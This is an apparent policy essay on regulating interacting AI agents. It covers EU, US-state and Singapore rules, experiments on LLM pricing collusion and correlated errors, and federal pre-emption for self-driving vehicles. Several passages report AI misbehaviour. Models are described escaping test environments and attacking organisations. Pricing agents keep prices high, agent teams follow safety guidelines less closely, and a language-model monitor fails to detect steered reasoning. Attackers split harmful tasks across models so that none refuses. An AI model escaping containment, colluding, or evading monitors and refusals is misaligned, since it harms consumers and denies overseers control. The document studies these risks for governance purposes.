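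An experiment by Anthropic shows that certifying an AI system in one setting can be a poor guide to how it performs in another. The company had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office, and Claude lost money by selling novelty metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Months later, with improved models and oversight tools and a second agent as "CEO", the business did much better. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

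The second part of the critique is the "many-hands problem", in which several companies share responsibility for an agent and none has full control. The split in knowledge between developers and their customers, which Reed and colleagues describe, makes the problem worse. The Act deals with it mainly by requiring one company to inform the next.

The 2026 amendments strengthened that requirement. A company that turns a general-purpose product into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give technical access for testing. But the original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt its product for high-risk use. The new provider would then be legally responsible for the product but have no right to the information. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt add that authorities check products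 only from time to time, while agents act continuously.

Still, there are good reasons for the Act's approach. *Regulating AI Agents* itself accepts that some risks are best handled in the model. If a developer trains its model not to reveal private data, every agent that uses the model benefits. Otherwise, thousands of smaller companies would each have to build their own filter. A shared model can spread a safeguard as easily as a fault. Product rules also give an authority a specific company to inspect and fine.

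The critique is also more about how a product behaves in its surroundings than about how many products affect one another. The vending agent failed because customers talked it into bad deals, which a tester could have discovered by having people bargain hard with it. Requiring realistic tests in each new setting, and repeating them after major changes, would answer much of the criticism and would still be product-level regulation. Such tests would not help with the fuel market or the standardised job applications, where the problem depends on what other companies' products do.

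### Models that never reach the market

A product law usually applies once somebody offers a product for sale or starts using it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The Act may not cover that model if it covers only models on the market.

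The case for an exemption rests on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), calls this a structural gap that arose because the Act's drafters had finished models in mind. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, likewise describes the Act as "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

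*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out how the Act might still apply to models that companies use internally. Companies often build their most capable models into agents for their own staff. An agent is an AI system, and the Act covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) suggests that a model inside such a system counts as being on the market. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since they list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

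However, the same recital exempts models that a company uses purely internally, if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo treats the question as open. A model is hard to describe as purely internal once it has entered another company's servers, but a defendant could still rely on the separate exemptions for research and testing.

Companies can use a model internally long before they release it. OpenAI's staff had access to GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and some models may never be released. The Commission interprets providers' duties broadly. It told Soares that they apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

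The AI Office has begun to test this position. In August 2026 it sent requests for information to more than 30 providers. In October, Euronews reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The following month the Commission also asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

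*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it has sent requests for information and is assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That complaint would concern a company's conduct, even though the law behind it is mainly about products. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

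Even if the Commission wins that argument, some of its powers are poorly suited to these cases. The AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but this achieves little if nobody outside the company can buy the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin tells Soares that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the provider fixes the problem.

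The EU AI Act's incident-reporting rules have a similar weakness. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required this incident to be reported but may not cover future incidents.

### Laws aimed at developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses unreleased models by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their most advanced models (quoted in Pistillo). The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

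New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

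Even so, the American laws do not regulate purely at the developer level. California still decides which companies its law covers partly by a model's training computation, the kind of trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised in SB 1047. Huxiu notes that California counts later retraining towards a model's total and that Illinois names development as a trigger, but that the core disclosure duties are still triggered by deployment. The real checks before release are California's assessments of internal use and Illinois's audits.

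The incidents of summer 2026 strengthen the case for regulating developers. The Hugging Face break-in confirmed Brundage's warning about models that a company runs only internally. The important decisions were how to isolate the test, who would watch it and who could stop it. Huxiu reports that outside experts found signs of trouble as early as May, when OpenAI's team saw unusual communications during testing but let training continue. An auditor with access to the company might have questioned that decision, but a test of the finished model would have come too late.

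Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about insiders and trade secrets applies here too. Someone can steal or sabotage a model before the company has named or priced it. A company-wide duty covers the model even if it never becomes a product, and covers its successor without new legislation.

How well this works depends on whether anyone can check what companies say. Illinois's audits are one way to check, but the first are more than a year away. The EU has the same problem, because many of its strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. Uuk describes an open letter that urges the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computation a company has used and whether its test results are correct.

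Developer-level laws also leave out smaller companies. The revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups the cost of compliance, which makes sense if the main danger is one extremely capable model, but less sense if it is a composition failure. Twenty companies with $100 million in revenue each could build agents on the same model and put them into thousands of businesses, all connected to the same marketplaces. Together they would earn $2 billion, four times the threshold, yet none would be covered. The model's developer might be covered, but it would not necessarily know what the twenty companies had built.

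A second gap is that SB 53 does not require large companies to study in advance how their agents affect each other. The law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident involving a frontier model, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each company's framework covers its own models. If agents from two companies caused a disaster together, California might receive two reports and could compare them, provided that federal law had not displaced the state's law by then.

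### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has addressed interaction more explicitly. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. It treats agents working together as a separate source of risk, since one agent's mistake can spread to others and agents can compete or coordinate in unintended ways. It recommends limiting the tools and data each agent can use, and testing agents together as well as individually.

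A company can follow this advice for the agents it controls. A bank, for instance, could run its fraud-detection and customer-service agents together for a month before letting either deal with the public, and restrict what its agents accept from outside. But it could not test the shopping agents its customers will bring, and because the framework is voluntary, the makers of those agents do not have to help.

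## What do experiments and incidents show about AI systems that interact?

In experiments, AI agents have kept prices high, blocked an emergency vehicle and leaked private information when researchers had them interact. Some of these results are composition failures, which no test of an agent on its own would reveal. Others are faults in a single product that a better test could have found. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations. The main exception, a study of German petrol stations, looked at software older than today's AI agents.

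### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. The drivers in Braess's road network are in conflict in this sense, although none of them wants to harm the others. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when they should compete, for example as sellers in a market.

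To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. A third model described a road scene to both, and each chose what to do. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without this training failed in only two.

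Each model followed the rules it had learned, so it could have passed a driving test in its own country. The researchers built the disagreement into the experiment, so it cannot show how often such failures would occur in practice. But it does show a fault that arises only when the two models interact. Somebody has to choose one convention for the road before a test of each model can check whether it complies.

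Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' own goals differ from the result society wants.

### Pricing agents that avoid competing

Economists found signs of collusion between pricing programs before language models could set prices. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues simulated a market whose sellers used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several rounds.

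Such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, which cast doubt on whether real firms would use them. Language models do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, therefore put them into the same kind of market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each round, firm 1 sells

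*q*₁ = 100 × *x*₁ / (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 1)

units, where *x* = e^(4 × (2 − *p*)) for a firm that charges the price *p*. A firm's *x* rises steeply as its price falls, and the 1 in the formula stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives the following profits per round.

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22 | 22 |
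| Both charge 1.93, the price a monopolist owning both would set | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66 and firm 2 charges 1.93 | 41 | 20 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. Both would earn about 50% more at the monopoly price, but each would then be tempted to undercut the other. High prices last only if the firms expect to lose more later from a price cut than they gain now.

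Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two firms in the same market, and instructed each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the agents could not message each other. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, set a price, and wrote notes for its next turn. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions.

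Both versions of the instructions led to prices above the competitive level. Agents told not to take actions that "undermine profitability" made profits close to a monopolist's. Agents told that a lower price usually sells more set lower prices. The first group also gave the right answer when asked about this effect, so the difference came from what the wording emphasised.

The agents' notes suggest a cause. Of their 239 sentences about price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. In 2026 the team reported that its main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

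A test of one agent alone would not have caught this. Fish and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 because it did best in a test with only one seller. High prices are the right answer in that test, so it measures skill at making money but does not show what happens when two skilled sellers share a market.

### The same agent with different rivals

In most of these runs, two identical agents faced each other. Real competitors are likely to differ, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters, using agents that ran on the model DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise profit over a long period, while a "short-sighted" one mainly pursued immediate profit.

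| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |
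| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, and so did having four or five sellers instead of two. A difference in model size hardly lowered them, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. So a patient agent can be harmless or expensive for customers, depending on its rivals.

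The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose a new price every round from a full record of past prices kept prices high, although theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents that worked from a summary and set out a range of prices for the next 25 rounds competed prices down. When the researchers mixed different set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other stayed just below it, and both could earn more than in a competitive market.

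Bichler and colleagues conclude that competition authorities need to examine more than an agent's model and prompt. The problem is not limited to language models, since one of the seven conventional learning programs they tested kept prices near the maximum when it faced a copy of itself.

### Can a warning or a certificate help?

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents kept prices high despite such an instruction. Keppo and colleagues found that an instruction not to collude did affect GPT-5-mini's behaviour.

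Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, first repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect was weaker. With the first version of the instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but with the second only 29 per cent did. Garra then tried three remedies:

- A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not bring them all the way down to the competitive level.
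- Deducting the damages that a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to that level.
- A third seller that set its prices at random had the strongest effect and pushed prices below the competitive benchmark.

These results are preliminary because they come from one inexpensive model. Still, the two remedies that worked best changed the market around the agents without changing the model or its instructions.

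*Collusion Risks* proposes requiring firms to certify their agents before letting them make market decisions. An examiner would put each agent into simulated markets and observe its prices. This would be a product-level rule with a more realistic test, and it should catch agents that collude with copies of themselves. Choosing the simulated rivals is difficult because the examiner cannot know which competitors the agent will meet after certification. An agent that passes against a Q-learning program may keep prices high against another patient agent.

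Examiners could not rely on an agent's written reasoning. In *Collusion Risks*, researchers steered agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not detect the change from the content of the agents' reasoning.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence on pricing comes from Germany, where some petrol stations use software to set their prices. Assad and colleagues (2024) compared profit margins, the gap between price and cost, before and after stations adopted the software. As Keppo and colleagues report, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted such software.

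This pattern is hard to explain by the quality of the software alone. If the software had simply been better at judging what customers would pay, it should also have raised margins at stations whose neighbours had not adopted it. An inspector who tested it at such a station would have found no rise. The pattern also fits the laboratory results, in which prices stayed highest when similar agents faced each other.

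The study's results call for caution because stations chose whether to adopt the software, so places where every station adopted it may have differed in other ways. The study also does not cover language models. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that firms had started using these models for pricing too recently to produce much public data.

Such data may come soon. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. They also cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That finding alone does not show whether the firms colluded or each set prices better on its own.

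### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The amount of common exposure depends partly on whether models from different developers fail independently. If they do, customers can spread their risk by using several. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In a second set, of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

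Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying from a second supplier may therefore offer less protection as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of this gap is harmless, because employers who judge applicants well should agree on who is unsuitable. The team also mentions theoretical work in which applicants benefit on average when employers use the same model, since those with several offers can choose among them.

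Later studies have also found large overlaps in models' errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, although a calculation from the overlap between pairs of models predicted only about 2 per cent. Comparing models two at a time can therefore underestimate how often all of them fail together. The result rests on only 17 problems, so a few faulty answer keys could change it noticeably.

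*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence that the models are similar than they seem, because forecasters share some error whenever an event surprises them. Two forecasters who always answered "50 per cent" would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

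Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why variety may help only a little. Suppose that two models each accept a share *p* of false claims, and let *ρ* measure how closely their errors coincide, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Both then accept the same false claim with probability

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 20 per cent and *ρ* is 0.36, this comes to 9.8 per cent. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2 per cent. Lowering *p* to 15 per cent instead, with *ρ* still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8 per cent.

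The team's measurements on 15 models are consistent with this. Pairing models from different families lowered *ρ* from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. When the team used another method to read the models' internal activity, shared errors rose slightly. A buyer who picks a less accurate second model for variety could end up with more shared errors.

Ordinary product tests already collect the data needed to measure this overlap, but a certificate that records only whether each model passed would leave that data out. None of these studies measured failures in actual use, so it is unclear how often shared mistakes on test questions lead to simultaneous failures at, for example, several banks.

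### A marketplace run by agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market to see what happens when AI agents represent both buyers and sellers. Each customer had an agent that searched for businesses, asked them questions, compared offers and paid. Each business had an agent that had information about its menu or services and could propose an order. The customers were invented, as were the businesses, which included Mexican restaurants and building contractors.

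The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

A tester could find this bias by giving one buying agent a few scripted offers and changing the order in which they arrive. The bias is therefore a fault of the product, although its effects would spread. If most buyers' agents had it, businesses would have reason to invest in fast replies instead of good food, and even a customer with a better agent might have fewer good restaurants to choose from. The search results are different because the marketplace's operator controls the search tool.

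Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that widespread use of AI can have collective effects that nobody can predict by studying a model. The pricing experiments support this view, but the first-offer bias shows that some collective problems have a cause in the model that testing can find. Goemans and colleagues want other rules to complement those for models, not replace them.

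### Agents alone and in teams

Companies also use teams of agents with different roles in the same task. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) tested such teams on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams achieved more of the business goal than the same model working alone, but followed the guidelines less closely.

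Testing the model alone would have missed this, because the single agent behaved better than the team. However, a company can test its own agents together, as Singapore's guidance recommends, and a regulator could require such testing by treating the whole team as one product.

The size of the problem seems to vary from task to task. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) warns that a difference between a team and a single agent on one task does not reliably predict the difference on other tasks. A regulator therefore could not test the model alone and then apply a standard correction for teamwork.

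Results on privacy are harder to interpret. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents, some of which held private information. OpenAI's models revealed private information 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent on an existing test with a single exchange. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the presence of other agents alone may not explain the gap.

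Agents in the simulation were also eight times as likely to reveal something sensitive after seeing another agent do so. The topic may explain part of this, since an agent that sees a disclosure is probably in a conversation that invites one. Explicit privacy instructions reduced disclosures, but the rate stayed above 37 per cent. A tester could look for this weakness by giving one agent a long conversation in which scripted participants share secrets. If the agent shares secrets too, its developer has a product fault to fix. When many agents with this fault interact, disclosures spread from one to another by contagion.

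### When a group does better

Teams in the *AI Organizations* experiment were better at the job itself than single agents, which is presumably why companies use them. Chen found that a mix of different models was more accurate than repeated answers from one model when the models were equally good. But combining models rarely beat the best single model without a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

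The Colombian law test shows how large that obstacle can be. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because the models that were wrong tended to give the same wrong answer.

Copies of one model add even less. If *ρ* again measures how closely errors coincide, *n* forecasters are worth about

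*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a *ρ* of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6 per cent of the time, and one agent alone 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

A second model can still improve safety if the rule for combining answers suits the task. Suppose a bank makes a payment only if two models both judge the invoice genuine. However much their errors overlap, the pair cannot let through more false invoices than the better model would alone. But the bank also holds up more genuine invoices, because either model can block a payment.

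### How much has the real world confirmed?

Critics of the pricing experiments say that a small simulated market leaves out changing demand, new competitors and managers who worry about their reputation. *Collusion Risks* replies that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as predictable seasons and the same competitors year after year. Both points are reasonable, so the laboratory figures are a poor guide to how much prices would rise in a real market. The petrol study supports the general pattern, but it cannot confirm a particular figure such as the 22 per cent in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. Automated trading and robotaxis have produced better-documented failures than AI agents that run on language models.

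There is even less evidence about agents that meet on open platforms. Priyanshu and colleagues modelled their simulation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but their figures are not measurements of the site. Outsiders usually cannot see an agent's instructions or tell whether a person wrote a post, so it is hard to know whether a striking exchange arose between the agents or came from their owners. Such contact does happen, though. In August 2026 Reid and colleagues reported that some organisations' agents were already dealing with unknown counterparts on the open internet.

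The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 are weak evidence of composition failures, because each began with one company's failure to contain its own model. In a stronger example, an attacker splits a harmful task into parts that look harmless and gives them to different models. *AI Organizations* cites research in which individually safe models produced harmful results this way. Testing the safety of each model separately would miss the attack, because no model receives a request it should refuse.

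## Who regulates the car and who the traffic, and why do Washington and the states dispute it?

In the United States, the federal government regulates cars, while states and cities regulate drivers and roads. Self-driving software is part of the car but does the driver's job, so both levels of government have a claim to regulate it. Congress is considering bills that would settle this dispute for cars and trucks, and it is debating a similar question about how far states may regulate AI developers. It is unclear in both debates who would deal with problems that arise when products interact.

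### The division of 1966

In the mid-1960s, road accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year. Congress responded with the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which required the federal government to set standards for the design and performance of new vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own cars comply. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws, and they run the roads together with cities.

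The Act also provides for *pre-emption*, in which national law displaces state or local law. Once a federal standard is in effect, a state can have a standard for the same aspect of performance only if the two are identical. The federal brake test allows 70 metres for a stop, so California could not require 60. This lets carmakers sell one design in all 50 states. Where no federal standard exists, a state can set its own. A state can also set a higher standard than the federal one for vehicles it buys for its own use, such as police cars.

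A separate clause preserves lawsuits. Meeting a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law judges have made through their decisions. Someone hurt in a car that met every standard can therefore sue, and a jury can find that the manufacturer should have done more. The two clauses are hard to reconcile because a large damages award can force a manufacturer to change a design, just as a state standard would.

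The Supreme Court dealt with this conflict in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had crashed a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that Honda should have fitted one. At the time, federal rules let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices that protect people automatically, and at first required such devices in only a tenth of new cars. The Court ruled for Honda, five to four. The majority reasoned that the government had deliberately sought a mix of devices, introduced gradually, and that a legal duty to fit airbags in every car would have obstructed that plan.

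*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) also involved a choice between two devices, but Mazda lost. Thanh Williamson died in a collision while wearing a lap belt in a Mazda minivan, and relatives in the same van who had lap-and-shoulder belts survived. Federal rules allowed either type of belt in her seat. No justice sided with Mazda, because the regulator had allowed lap belts mainly to save money and had no policy of keeping both types in use.

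A lawsuit over a car that meets the standards can therefore go ahead unless it would defeat an important aim of the federal rule. For self-driving cars, the outcome could depend largely on the reasons regulators give for their rules. A manufacturer can rely on *Geier* if regulators say they want companies to try different safety designs, but *Williamson* makes that defence much weaker if they merely permit several designs.

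### When the driver is part of the product

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a self-driving taxi after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of the violation instead.

It is harder to decide who should judge whether the software is fit to drive. A state tests people before it lets them drive, so it might want to test software too. But if it refused a licence to software that failed, it would in effect ban a type of vehicle because of its performance, and vehicle performance has been mainly a federal matter since 1966. If the federal government required every self-driving car to pull over for ambulances, it would be regulating the vehicle's performance but also writing a traffic rule.

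A driving licence covers one person, but one version of a program can drive thousands of cars, and an update can change how they all drive overnight. This is a good reason for a national test, since 50 states would otherwise examine the same program. It is also a reason for cities to want a say, because a shared fault would affect many cars on their streets at once. When robotaxis stopped in San Francisco, the city had to deal with the blocked traffic, but state agencies controlled the permits.

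No federal standard currently covers the driving itself, so the 1966 pre-emption clause leaves states room to act. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks have met public wariness, opposition and lawsuits as they move from testing into regular use.

### Federal rules for driving behaviour

Federal officials could shift the boundary without a new law. Some of their work removes requirements that make sense only for a human driver. In June 2026, for example, the Department of Transportation proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*.

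Writing requirements for the driving itself is harder. In July, the administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Specialists call the abilities a vehicle needs for this *behavioral competencies*. One might be noticing a stopped school bus with flashing lights and waiting behind it.

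An examiner could check this competency with one car and one bus on a closed track, so a standard for it would be product-level regulation. But the standard would also make the 1966 pre-emption clause relevant. If a state required driverless cars to stop further from a school bus than the federal standard did, a manufacturer could argue that both rules covered the same aspect of performance and that the state's rule was therefore invalid. The state would reply that it had written a traffic law, and a court would have to decide.

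That conflict probably won't arise soon. Agencies normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments before issuing a final rule, and in July officials were still deciding what to require.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

In February 2026, Representative Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the leading bill on self-driving cars in the U.S. House, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390). The bill would bar companies from selling a self-driving car without a *safety case*, a set of claims, arguments and evidence that supports the company's conclusion that the car does not pose an unreasonable risk.

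A safety case for a robotaxi would state where and when the car can drive, for example only in Phoenix and never in snow. The company would set out the hazards it analysed and the results it considered good enough. It would also explain how the car meets a list of competencies, such as responding to cyclists and emergency vehicles, obeying state and local traffic law, and stopping safely when it cannot continue.

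The company would write the safety case itself and give it to the government only on request. This is still self-certification, but a written argument replaces a fixed test like the one for brakes. An argument can cover far more situations than a test track, but officials need considerable expertise to find the weak points in a long document written by the people who know the software best. The bill would require the Department of Transportation to turn the requirement into a formal safety standard by the end of September 2027.

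The bill would connect the two halves of the 1966 division because one of the competencies is obeying traffic law. If a city banned stopping outside a fire station, the manufacturer would have to show that its cars can comply. But each safety case covers one version of one company's software, and it does not have to address what happens when hundreds of the company's cars meet or when they share a street with a competitor's.

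The bill would restrict the states in two main ways. They could not ban the sale of a self-driving car that has a safety case, and they could not require manufacturers to send them reports of serious crashes. The table shows how the bill would apply to some measures that a state or city might consider.

| State or city measure | Likely result under the bill |
|---|---|
| A ban on selling self-driving cars that have a safety case | Barred |
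| A duty to report serious crashes to the state | Barred, but the state could use a federal database |
| Speed limits, registration, inspections and insurance rules | Allowed |
| A limit on robotaxis in the city centre at rush hour | Probably allowed, as "congestion management" |
| A duty to report robotaxis that block a street without a crash | Probably allowed |
| A rule that every self-driving car must have a person on board | Unclear |

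The bill's effect on the last measure is unclear because it bars laws that prohibit sales "in whole or in part". A rule requiring a driver in the car is not obviously a ban on selling it, but a company could argue that a driverless car is worth little if it needs a driver.

The power to manage congestion is the most important one for interacting vehicles. Suppose a lane can carry 875 cars an hour and already has 850. If a robotaxi company sends another 100 empty cars an hour through it to reach waiting customers, a queue forms and grows by 75 cars an hour. No safety case would cover this, since each car drives well. Under the bill, the city could still limit the number of empty cars or charge for them.

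It would need information to do so, and the federal database would not provide much. Every three months, companies would report the total distance their cars had driven. They would also report crashes that involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. If a hundred robotaxis stopped at once and delayed an ambulance without hitting anything, the event would not appear in the database. A state could probably demand such reports itself, because the bill prevents it only from asking for crash reports.

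The protection for traffic laws and congestion management limits only the bill's own pre-emption clause, so a company could still use the 1966 clause to challenge a local rule that differed from a future federal standard on driving behaviour.

### Trucks

The division of 1966 is less clear for trucks. When a truck operates across state lines, federal rules already cover the driver as well as the vehicle, including the driver's hours. Federal officials can also override state truck safety rules that they consider an unnecessary burden, as they did in 2018 with California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers.

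The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, would extend this approach to self-driving trucks, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight. The House transport committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May, but the full House had not passed it, despite the article's title.

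The bill gives the government two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, in a safety case, that a self-driving truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. It would also require a human operator on board if the truck carried certain hazardous materials or mainly children. People who drive or assist trucks remotely would have to be in the United States, and time spent monitoring a truck would count towards their legal limit on driving hours.

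A committee of companies, unions, police, insurers and others would recommend further rules. One question for it is how many trucks a remote worker can supervise safely. If each of *n* trucks needs help a share *p* of the time, independently of the others, then two or more need help at the same moment with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

With *p* at 1 per cent, this is 0.4 per cent for 10 trucks and 3.6 per cent for 30. But a snowstorm could make all 30 trucks request help within minutes, however acceptable either number might seem.

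### Who wants what

Developers of self-driving vehicles want one set of national rules. A truck driving from Houston to Los Angeles passes through four states, and its owner does not want to have to pick up a human driver at a border because the next state might require one. The American Trucking Associations, which represent haulage companies, support another bill to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across all states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

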